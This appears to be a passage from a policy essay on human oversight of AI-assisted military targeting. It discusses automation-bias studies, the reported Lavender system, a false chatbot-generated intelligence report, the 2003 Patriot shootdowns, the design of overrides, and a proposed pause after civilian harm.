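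Competence includes understanding the software as well as the target. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the same hearing that small changes in the inputs to statistical AI systems can produce very different outputs. He called for specialised training for people who work with targeting systems. An analyst who doesn't know about this weakness may assume that a label with a high score would stay the same if the camera angle changed.

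Freedom to refuse means that an officer can say no without damaging her career or having to prove that the target is innocent. "I can't confirm this" has to be enough reason to refuse, since Article 57 puts the duty to verify on the attacker. Small differences in effort also matter, because a tired analyst has a reason to approve if approval takes one click and refusal opens a form.

### Why people accept wrong recommendations

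Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when an analyst approves a "missile launcher" that is really a water tanker. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something the software didn't flag, such as a family beside a truck. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. The crew of the Vincennes had correct data from Aegis and acted against it.

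Automation bias arises because checking takes effort, the machine is usually right, and a person who has checked fifty correct recommendations comes to see checking as a waste of time. Bode notes that people defer more under pressure and stress, both normal in war. Better software can make the problem worse. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

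*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes an apparent case from the Iran war that CNN uncovered. An analyst using AI reported that a Chinese ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was entirely false, but US forces prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the mistake. Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias, which may be right, but CNN did not establish how the analyst had used the AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources.

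### Students, cadets and the public

In the classic experiment, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA, and it matches the one she published with two colleagues in 1999. Each student kept a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid sometimes failed but that the gauges and the map were always right.

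The aid failed to alert students to six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students could have seen that each was wrong by checking the gauges or map, but on average they followed 3.92 of them, or about 65 per cent.

Overall, though, the students with the aid did better, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. The experiment shows that an aid can reduce the total number of errors while making people much worse at catching the errors that remain, which are the ones a human reviewer is there to catch. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94 per cent, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility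 for the task made more errors of both kinds.

Professionals make these errors too, not just students with little at stake in a laboratory. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied airline-type pilots in simulated flights with similar traps. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. That is only a correlation, and careful people may feel more accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing cues that had never appeared.

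*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports a later experiment on the same question, using a military task. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or to an enemy. In most rounds, participants gave an initial answer, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" that was randomly right or wrong, and could then change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge of AI is dangerous. But these figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a lower rate isn't necessarily better.

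For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Participants had seven or ten seconds to compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which everyone could check the advice by looking at the picture.

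Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the study's statistical model estimates rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that military training protects people. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77 per cent correct in practice against the public's 52 per cent. The analysis adjusted for that, but the public had also answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Nobody in the experiment was tired, under fire or working through a list of a thousand names, and the design could not measure errors of omission.

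Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they treat as algorithm aversion. But their 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice would yield (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). The trials therefore appear to include rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and kept it, which does not show aversion. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the aid as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was correct. An army whose officers respond to such descriptions has to make sure the descriptions are true.

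Several differences could explain why Skitka's students followed about 65 per cent of wrong instructions and the cadets only about 8 per cent. The students were busy with other tasks, and their aid was right far more often than the cadets'. The cadets had also committed to an answer before they saw any advice. An analyst with a long list and software that is usually right is probably closer to the students' position.

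### Lavender

The best-known claim about automation bias in war concerns Israel's Lavender system, which reportedly marked suspected militants in Gaza. Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an article in +972 Magazine by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. The article relies on six unnamed intelligence sources, according to The Conversation.

One source said that he typically gave each target about 20 seconds before authorising a bombing, just long enough to make sure that the person Lavender had marked was male. Abraham, quoted in Longreads (2024), writes that the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone. Common Dreams reports that a source called B. told him that officers at first checked whether the machine had made a mistake, but came to rely on it. One would expect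 people to behave this way with an aid that is usually right.

Lavender also has a widely quoted error rate of about 10 per cent. According to Ynetnews, the sources said that an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's results and concluded that it was 90 per cent accurate, and that the army then approved its extensive use. The published accounts don't explain how the unit decided who in the sample really was a militant. Some of those whom Lavender marked reportedly had only a loose connection to a militant group, so the error rate depends heavily on how close a connection makes someone a militant. The rate also counts only misidentified people, not relatives who died with a correctly identified man. The Conversation describes another reported system that told the military when a marked man had returned home, often to his family.

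If the account is accurate, more time alone would not have fixed the check, because confirming that a target is male catches only the errors in which the software has marked a woman. A male teacher whom the software had confused with a militant would pass however long the officer looked. Officers needed independent evidence at least as much as time. Ynetnews also quotes an intelligence officer who said that superiors "were always pressuring us, to provide more targets", which suggests that officers were also under pressure not to refuse.

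The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute much of this. In a reply to the Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), they said that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, they rejected outright the claim that they had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said that under their rules "analysts must conduct independent examinations" of targets. In their reply, they also said that they direct strikes only at military targets and follow the rules of proportionality and precautions.

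The reply doesn't settle what happened, because some analysts could have taken 20 seconds even under a rule that they must examine targets independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim about seconds was probably wrong and that the real issue was the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, but that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the IDF's systems. The figures of 20 seconds and 10 per cent are best treated as serious allegations from insiders. Logs of review times and refusals would help greatly in establishing what happened, but the IDF have not published any.

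### What ten minutes per target would cost

In a hypothetical example, a staff has 1,000 nominated targets, of which 100 are wrong. It can spend either 20 seconds or ten minutes reviewing each one. The quick review catches 20 per cent of the wrong targets and the slow one catches 80 per cent.

| | 20 seconds each | Ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing time | 5.6 person-hours | About 167 person-hours |
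| Eight-hour shifts | Less than one | 21 |
| Wrong targets caught (assumed) | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong targets approved | 80 | 20 |

The slow review takes 161 more hours and prevents 60 wrongful strikes, or about 2.7 analyst hours for each strike prevented. Few things an army could do with that time would save more people. Staffing 21 shifts a day would keep seven reviewers on duty around the clock. It would roughly double the 20-person cell from the US exercises but preserve nearly all of the labour saving.

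The catch rates are the weak part of the calculation, because nobody has published them for a real targeting staff. If extra time raised the rate only from 20 to 30 per cent, preventing each strike would take 16 hours of extra review. This could easily happen if the reviewers spent the ten minutes looking at the same picture.

A staff can also divide its time unequally. With the same 167 hours, it could give 40 minutes to each of 200 targets in populated areas and two and a half minutes to each of the other 800. But somebody has to sort the targets first, and a school that the database lists as a barracks could get only the shorter review.

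### Remedies

| Remedy | Evidence | Extra work for 1,000 targets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human assessment before the AI's | Indirect; Kahn and colleagues used this order but did not compare it with another | Up to 167 hours at ten minutes each | The analyst knows that something flagged the object |
| Displayed uncertainty | Cadets trusted an aid more if told it was well tested | Little reviewing time, but continual testing | A misleading score misleads the reviewer |
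| Written reason for approval | Imposed accountability did not significantly change pilots' performance | 17 hours at one minute each | Stock phrases |
| Cap on targets per reviewer | None of these experiments tested one | None beyond the review time it protects | Reviewers may not use the time |
| Second reviewer | No effect in Skitka's crews | Another 167 hours at ten minutes each | Both may rely on one faulty source |
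| Training about automation bias | Fewer errors of commission, no change in omissions | A few hours per reviewer | Many errors remain |

Another experiment in Skitka's report tested second reviewers and training, with 144 students working in crews of one or two. Some students learned that they could verify the automated aid's instructions, others that they must, and a third group also heard about automation bias and the errors it causes. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Adding a second person, ordering students to verify and displaying the prompt made no significant difference. Crews that had learned about the bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, against 3.84 for those with normal training. The training was useful and easy to provide, but these crews still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions.

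Second reviewers may still be useful under better conditions than those in the experiment, where the co-pilots looked at the same screen as the pilots and had 75 multiplication problems to do. A second reviewer in a targeting cell should work separately, use different sources and give a verdict before learning the first reviewer's. If each reviewer caught 80 per cent of the 100 wrong targets, one reviewer alone would let 20 through, and two whose mistakes were unrelated would let 4 through. If both misread the same old photograph, the number would be close to 20 again.

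Recording a human assessment first has the best rationale, because it stops the recommendation from shaping what the analyst looks for. The analyst would see the imagery without the label, write down what the object appears to be, and only then see the software's answer. If the two disagreed, the target would go back for vetting. The method takes a lot of analysts' time, and it can't work for detection, since nobody could search all the footage unaided. It makes most sense for buildings in populated areas and for people whom software has proposed by name.

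A displayed confidence score helps only if it matches the real error rate in current conditions. Even then it may not be enough. Students in Skitka's study knew their automated aid was fallible and still followed it. A more useful display would show the analyst what to check, such as the age of the newest image.

Written reasons quickly get worse if analysts are allowed to write only "meets criteria". The form should ask for one piece of evidence that did not come from the system that made the recommendation. Analysts should fill it in before the strike, because the pilots' false memories suggest that an honest officer may later remember a check that never happened. Refusing a recommendation should require no more writing than approving it.

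A cap on the number of targets each reviewer handles per shift is the crudest remedy and probably the one to adopt first. At ten minutes per target, a reviewer can handle 48 in an eight-hour shift without a break, so a realistic cap would be about 40. A commander who wants 1,000 targets by tomorrow then has to find 25 reviewers or accept fewer targets. Without a cap, reviewers meet the extra demand by spending less time on each file, and nobody has to approve the shorter reviews.

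None of this helps an analyst who expects trouble for refusing a target. Commanders can make refusal easier by leaving approval counts out of performance reports and automatically returning refused targets to vetting. A superior who overrules a refusal should have to sign for that decision. No experiment described here tested these measures, but a commander has good reason to ask why a reviewer refused nothing in a busy month.

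### Does slower review lose battles?

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief objects that as long as a person decides, the whole cycle runs at human speed, and an opponent who takes that person out of the decision may act far faster. That makes human review a structural disadvantage as well as a safeguard. The piece adds that reviewers who redo the AI's work defeat much of the purpose of having it, but if they don't redo the work, there is much less point in having reviewers.

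Checking a conclusion can take much less time than reaching it, which makes the dilemma less severe than it looks. Software may search months of footage to find a building, but a person needs only minutes to check who uses it now. The school at Minab had its own website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Military Times. It is still unclear whether AI helped select the school, but a reviewer with ten minutes, an internet connection and the authority to stop the strike would have had a fair chance of saving more than a hundred children.

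The objection also confuses the delay for one target with the work for all of them. At ten minutes each, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 167 hours of labour, but with enough reviewers each target waits only ten minutes. Review need not delay a strike on a fixed site on the opening day of a war at all, because the attacker chooses the date and can do the reviewing beforehand. The Cipher Brief's most detailed evidence comes from cyber defence, where attackers can exploit a flaw within hours of its disclosure. According to the piece, the case for speed is harder to make when the result is a lethal strike.

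For mobile targets the cost is real, since a launcher that escapes during the review may go on to kill people. Let *p* be the share of nominations that are right, *c* the extra share of wrong ones that slower review catches, and *d* the share of right ones it loses, because they move away or because the reviewer rejects them by mistake. If *S* is the harm of a wrongful strike and *M* the harm of losing a real target, slower review does less harm overall when

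(1 − *p*) × *c* × *S* > *p* × *d* × *M*.

With the illustrative figures, *p* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.6. If a wrongful strike and a lost target are equally bad, slower review is worth it as long as it loses fewer than about one real target in 15. If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad, slower review is worth it even if it loses up to 60 per cent of real targets. A command post will almost never move in ten minutes, so slower review is clearly worth it. It may well not be worth it for a launcher that drives off within minutes, and it certainly isn't for a rocket already in the air. For such targets, as with C-RAM, people have to make the judgement before they switch the system on.

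## Building overrides and knowing what can be reversed

Even careful reviewers approve some wrong targets, and a building used by the military in the morning may hold civilians by the afternoon. Someone must therefore be able to halt a targeting process that is already under way. An override can mean rejecting a recommendation, cancelling an approved strike, stopping a weapon in operation, or suspending a whole system after harm. A force can be good at one of these and unable to do the others.

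For each override, the designer has to decide who may use it, what signal will prompt them and what safe state it leads to. A safe state is one in which the system can remain without causing further harm. An armed drone in mid-air can't simply stop as a conveyor belt can, so the designer has to decide where it will go.

| Override | Who may use it | Signal it needs | Safe state | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
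| Rejecting a recommendation | Any reviewer | Missing, old or contradictory evidence | The nomination returns to vetting with the reason attached | The software proposes the same target again to someone else |
| Cancelling an approved strike | Anyone may call a hold; only the approving commander or a superior may lift it | New facts about the target, or a fault in the intelligence | The crew holds or returns, and the target leaves the mission file | The news does not reach the crew in time |
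| Stopping a weapon in operation | The operator or the supervising commander | Live video or position data | The weapon circles, disarms or flies to empty ground | The link drops, or the weapon is too close to turn |
| Suspending a system | A commander above the units that use it | A pattern of errors, or credible reports of grave harm | Staff work by a slower method that they have practised | Nobody knows which strikes used the system, or the force cannot work without it |

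When an analyst rejects a building as a target, software that runs every night on the same data will propose it again the next morning, perhaps to an analyst who doesn't know about the rejection. The system has to keep the rejection and the reason for it in the building's record until someone has new evidence.

The person who learns that a clinic has moved into the target building is seldom the commander who approved the strike. It may be an analyst on another shift, or a liaison officer who has just spoken to an aid organisation. The table therefore allows anyone to call a hold but restricts who can lift it. An unnecessary hold on a fixed target usually delays the strike by a few hours.

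Stopping a weapon depends most on engineering. The loitering munition over the valley can climb and circle while its fuel lasts. It can destroy itself safely over open ground, but not over a market. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, mentions a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat. The Coast Guard had to rescue the tugboat's captain. The piece argues for binding rules and doesn't give a technical cause, so it's unclear whether the operators had no stop command or one that didn't work.

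Suspending the software requires someone who can see errors across units, because a single operator may see only one of the errors in a pattern. It also requires a fallback for processing targets. A force that has come to rely on a cell of 20, like the one in the exercises with Maven, will lose nearly all of its capacity to process targets if it suspends the software, so its commanders will be very reluctant to order it.

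### What someone can still undo

Actions in the targeting chain become harder to reverse as they approach the target:

| Action | How to undo it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | Edit the record | Copies in other systems |
| Nomination | Withdraw it and tell every recipient | Suspicion of the site, and entries on other lists |
| Order | Countermand it and wait for each unit to confirm | Units that did not receive the message |
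| Aircraft in flight | Recall it by radio | Spent fuel, risk to the crew and perhaps an alarmed opponent |
| Released weapon | Divert or disarm it, if it has a link and enough time | An explosion or wreckage somewhere else |
| Death | Nobody can undo it | The death |

The ranking is only a rule of thumb. A crew in radio contact may be easier to stop than a nomination that has gone to an ally's computers. The ranking also doesn't account for whether anyone will notice the error. A database entry is the easiest item on the list to change, but a false one can remain for years if nobody doubts it.

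A false entry can be corrected only until others act on it. Suppose an analyst wrongly records a building as a command post. The entry is copied into two target lists, and each list is copied into three mission files, making eight copies. The analyst later corrects the original. If the correction has a 95 per cent chance of reaching each copy, independently of the others, the chance that it reaches all eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. In about one case in three, at least one copy still lists the building as a command post. If a pilot strikes the building using that copy, correcting it afterwards cannot undo the harm to the people inside.

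The remedy is to make fewer copies. A mission file can link to the original entry, and the aircraft's software can check the entry's status shortly before weapon release and block the release if an analyst has withdrawn the entry. An aircraft without a data connection can't do this, but its mission file can include an expiry time, after which the crew needs fresh confirmation.

For most fixed targets, a force can reverse the decision to cancel a strike. If a suspected command post does turn out to be one, the force can strike it the next day, but it can't undo a strike on a clinic. This is a good reason to make holding fire the default whenever someone raises a serious doubt. The reasoning doesn't apply to air defence, because a crew that wrongly holds fire may be killed a minute later.

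### The timing test

An override works only if it takes effect before the point of no return, the last moment at which an attack can still be cancelled. Four delays come first. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it means and transmit the command, and the command then has to take effect. The test is

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(transmit) + *t*(take effect) < *T*,

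where *T* is the time left before the point of no return when the warning sign first appears.

Suppose a missile with a data link is flying towards the truck, and a car with a family inside pulls up beside it. The missile can still avoid them if it starts to turn away within 30 seconds. The operator notices the car after 12 seconds and needs another 10 to be sure that it isn't part of the launcher's crew. Sending the command takes 5 seconds, and the missile takes 4 to respond. It therefore starts to turn after 31 seconds, one second too late, and the family dies even though every component worked and the operator made the right decision.

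A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that this missile responds to a stop command within nine seconds, but that figure leaves out the operator's 22 seconds, which bring the total to 31.

An override can come too late even when the average delay is within the available window. If the total delay is normally distributed with a mean of 25 seconds and a standard deviation of 5, about 16 per cent of overrides will miss a 30-second window. For 99 per cent to succeed, the window would have to be about 37 seconds. Designers should therefore run the test with the times of slow and tired operators.

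A designer whose system fails the test can shorten the delays or lengthen the window. An alert that highlights any new vehicle near the target might cut the time to notice one from 12 seconds to 4, and the total to 23. Releasing the missile from farther away gives the operator more time, but it also gives more cars time to arrive. A third option is to reverse the default, so that the missile turns away unless the operator renews permission shortly before the point of no return. Hesitation then aborts the strike, but an operator who has renewed permission a hundred times may do it again out of habit, as the research on automation bias would suggest.

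Slow operations can fail the test too. An aid organisation might email at two o'clock to say that a clinic has moved into a building due to be struck at four. If the liaison office doesn't read its messages until five, two hours isn't enough time for the warning to stop the strike.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, with aircraft already in the air, the US military called off the boarding of a Chinese ship that had been falsely reported to carry nuclear components. The case appears to be one of automation bias, but it is also an example of a late override. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

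Ynetnews relays CNN's account of the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials examined the report more closely and discovered that a chatbot had helped to produce it and had got the cargo wrong. The military abandoned the operation.

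On the ranking, the error had reached the stage of aircraft in flight. Recalling the aircraft was probably the easy part. The boarding was stopped because someone decided to check where the claim had come from while there was still time to act on the answer. Holding off is also less risky when the target is a ship, because it moves slowly and the force can usually still find it the next day.

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Colleagues have some reason to question a chatbot's answer, but the same claim in the usual format looks like any other finished intelligence. Reformatting the claim also helped turn a mistake that one analyst could have deleted into a document that many people were acting on.

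CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The published accounts don't say who asked for the closer look, whether a rule required it, how much time was left, or whether the analyst had compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that these accounts rest on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is one person's estimate of how China would have reacted.

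Three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. The article adds that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failure. The senators write that the Pacific command distributed the false intelligence, but CNN reports that the command supplied the information the analyst fed to the chatbot. An inquiry would have to determine which account is right before anyone could say which office should have caught the error.

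Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that the government has no single set of standards for verifying what such tools produce. If so, the boarding may have been stopped only because someone happened to be curious. A designer can make that check compulsory by requiring someone who did not write the report to open the primary source, in this case the manifest, before an operation moves to a step that is harder to reverse. Doing this before take-off might have caught the error before any aircraft were in the air.

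### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects with radar, classifies them with software and can shoot them down with missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In both cases the operators fired, although they could have chosen not to.

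The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, the Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew checked for a signal from the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which replies automatically when another unit interrogates it. They got no reply and fired. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide and complied with their rules of engagement.

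A minute is nearly twice the 31 seconds in the missile example, so this override could have passed the timing test. But the crew saw almost nothing that would have given them a reason to use it. The inquiry found that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were based on missiles worldwide, not the narrower threat from Iraq's, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.

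The Ministry of Defence writes that the Army had also trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, and the two men aboard would have survived. But a crew that believed the display had good reason to think that waiting would get them killed.

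Hawley (2007), who studied the shootdowns for the Army Research Laboratory, traces these failures back much further in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. He found that operational tests had already shown Patriot's software misclassifying aircraft, but this information did not reach operator training, and software upgrades did not fully fix the problem. Over 25 years, added automation had gradually turned the crews from operators into supervisors, without a matching change in their training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Its board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

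According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, drew attention to how rare real threats were. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, though, the batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties, but those two were 18 per cent of the 11 objects that US batteries fired on during the war. An operator who has heard only that the software almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile would be far too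 confident in any particular alarm.

The officials who examined the report on the Chinese ship had another source to consult and could wait without endangering themselves. The Patriot crew had a faulty label, a silent transponder that seemed to confirm it, and radio contact with a neighbouring battery. A picture of the surrounding airspace would have helped the crew more than extra seconds. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions, supported by changes to software, displays and training. It also recommended better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

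### What overrides cost

Giving the operators more control would also have carried a risk, because crews who hesitated over every alarm might have let a missile through. The Defense Science Board reports that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that none of them caused damage or loss of life.

As a rough calculation, suppose that the crews in all 11 American engagements had waited a little longer, that this would have saved both aircraft, and that each of the nine real missiles would then have got through with probability *l*. Waiting would have saved two aircraft but led to an expected 9 × *l* missile strikes. If a missile strike does as much harm as the loss of an aircraft, waiting is better when *l* is below 2/9, or about 22 per cent. If a strike on a crowded camp does ten times as much harm, the limit falls to about 2 per cent.

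The crews could have treated alarms differently depending on the label. Ten of the 11 engagements were against objects that the software had labelled as ballistic missiles, and nine of those labels were correct. The only object labelled as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. A single case can't establish an error rate, but it fits the British inquiry's finding that the criteria for that label were too broad. A rule to wait for confirmation only when this label appeared would have left the defence against ballistic missiles unchanged. It would not have saved the F/A-18, which the software had labelled as a ballistic missile.

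An enemy can also attack an override that works by radio. An opponent who can forge the stop command can switch off the weapon, so the command needs authentication, which can fail when it is most needed, as the Tornado's transponder did. Jamming is easier than forgery. If the weapon carries on when it loses contact, a jammer can disable the override, and if it aborts, a jammer can protect any target. Aborting is the better choice for an attack on a building, because the attacker can try again. A ship defending itself against incoming missiles may have to let its weapons carry on without contact. A weapon with no radio link has no override to jam, so people have to set its limits before launch.

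Overrides can also give false reassurance. Michael Santoro, who writes on AI governance, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that late human overrides are the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat. He reasons that the operator has no more information than the system, has less capacity to process it, and is under great stress. His example is a white van in a combat zone, where intelligence has linked a white van to a threat and little else is known. He writes that if cues such as the van's movements are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can put them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition. He wants commanders to decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against wrongful strikes. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is failing instead of second-guessing individual decisions.

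The Tornado case supports much of Santoro's argument, since tighter criteria loaded before the war would have protected the aircraft better than a last-minute veto. But the argument depends on the operator knowing no more than the system, and a designer can change that. For example, the Patriot crew could get information from an air controller that their own radar could not provide. The Chinese ship is a stronger counterexample because late human scrutiny caught the error, although the people involved had much more time than a soldier facing a van.

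His alternative also has a weakness, because failures of the whole system may become visible only after several people have died. In a war with 11 engagements, two wrong ones are hardly enough to show a pattern. Operators who watch for drift and operators who can stop a single attack protect against different errors, and a force that has the resources for both should have both. It shouldn't count the veto as protection without evidence that people can use it. A commander who believes that operators will catch nine out of ten wrong strikes may accept software that he would otherwise reject. If they catch only two out of ten, eight times as many wrong strikes will get through as he expects.

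### A mandatory pause after grave civilian harm

A force can't undo a strike that has killed people, but it can stop using the system before the same fault kills others. In the United States, this doesn't happen automatically. Brian Hudson points out in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that the Pentagon gave Maven long-term status as a "program of record" in March 2026 while it was still investigating the strike on the school at Minab. The role of AI in that strike remains undisclosed.

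Hudson proposes that Congress create a "civilian stop rule". If credible evidence showed that a strike had gravely harmed civilians, the military would have to temporarily stop using the system in comparable missions, let independent reviewers examine the data and the approvals, and tell the public what part the system had played. He borrows the idea from software engineering, where some teams use an "error budget". When a service fails more often than the team has agreed to accept, the team stops new releases until engineers have found and fixed the cause. He also cites Red Cross advice to retest or suspend AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability, safety or legality, and the duty in the law of war to cancel or suspend unlawful attacks. That duty concerns individual attacks, so it supports the proposal only by analogy.

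The rule could have very serious drawbacks. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If that is right, suspending all of Maven would come close to suspending the air campaign, and staff who hurriedly returned to older methods might make worse mistakes. An enemy could also try to trigger a pause by inventing casualties or placing fighters among civilians. And the rule would give a force one more reason to deny that civilians had died or that AI was involved.

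The proposal meets some of these objections, since it requires credible evidence and covers only comparable missions. Its effect would depend mostly on which missions count as comparable. After the Tornado was shot down, a pause limited to engagements of supposed anti-radiation missiles would have reduced protection very little, but it would not have saved the F/A-18, which was misclassified as a ballistic missile. A pause on all automatic classification might have saved its pilot but exposed thousands of troops to ballistic missiles. After a strike on a school, the pause should probably cover every fixed target identified from the same database or from imagery of similar age. Strikes on those targets can wait, and the review can begin with them. Defence against incoming fire could continue under tighter criteria.

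The pause would also have to cover targets the system has already nominated. If Maven stopped on Monday but crews kept striking targets it had nominated on Sunday, the pause would protect nobody until the list ran out. Every open nomination within the scope of the pause should go back to vetting, and commanders should hold strikes they have already approved on the same evidence.

All of this requires the force to know where it used the system. Hehir writes that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been involved. A stop rule would never apply to such a strike, however many people had died. A record of which software contributed to each nomination is therefore the part of Hudson's proposal to build first, and it is also the cheapest. The Pentagon could start keeping one without waiting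 for Congress.

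## Setting limits in advance when nobody can intervene

A commander can suspend a system, and an operator can call off a strike, only while they have a connection to the weapon and time to use it. An enemy can jam the connection. A missile can arrive so fast that a defender who pauses to confirm the threat always fails the timing test for overrides. A mass attack can involve more simultaneous engagements than the people on duty can follow, even if they could easily check any one of them. In these cases, people have to set the weapon's limits before they switch it on.

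Watts notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, to the British Parliament, that British forces have run air-defence systems within set control parameters for decades. These systems include Phalanx, a short-range gun that protects ships from missiles.

Ukraine's Octopus interceptor does a similar job against drones, without a person approving each interception. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass attack can lead to more deaths than it prevents. If 60 drones cover the last 10 kilometres to a city in 200 seconds, a single operator would have to approve an interception every 3.3 seconds. Ten operators would each have 33 seconds per drone, but the piece reports that Ukrainian front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength.

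A large number of targets doesn't by itself justify removing human review. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds. Unlike an incoming drone, most of these can wait for a reviewer.

### Ukraine's drones after the link is lost

Small attack drones usually depend on a radio link, which both sides in Ukraine jam. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes the standard solution, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy. An operator finds and designates a target, and software steers the drone for the final seconds, staying locked on even if jamming cuts the link.

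The operator has then decided what to attack and whether it is worth attacking. The software only has to keep track of the same vehicle in the picture. It can make mistakes, such as following a bus after a truck it was tracking passes behind it. But the situation has little time to change, because a drone that locks on from 500 metres and flies at 100 kilometres an hour arrives in 18 seconds.

There is little evidence on results. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. Flying ten times as many of these drones could produce the same rise with no improvement in accuracy, and the figure doesn't cover strikes on the wrong object. In tests that September, drones had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. The tests didn't measure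 whether the software would break off an attack on a wrong target.

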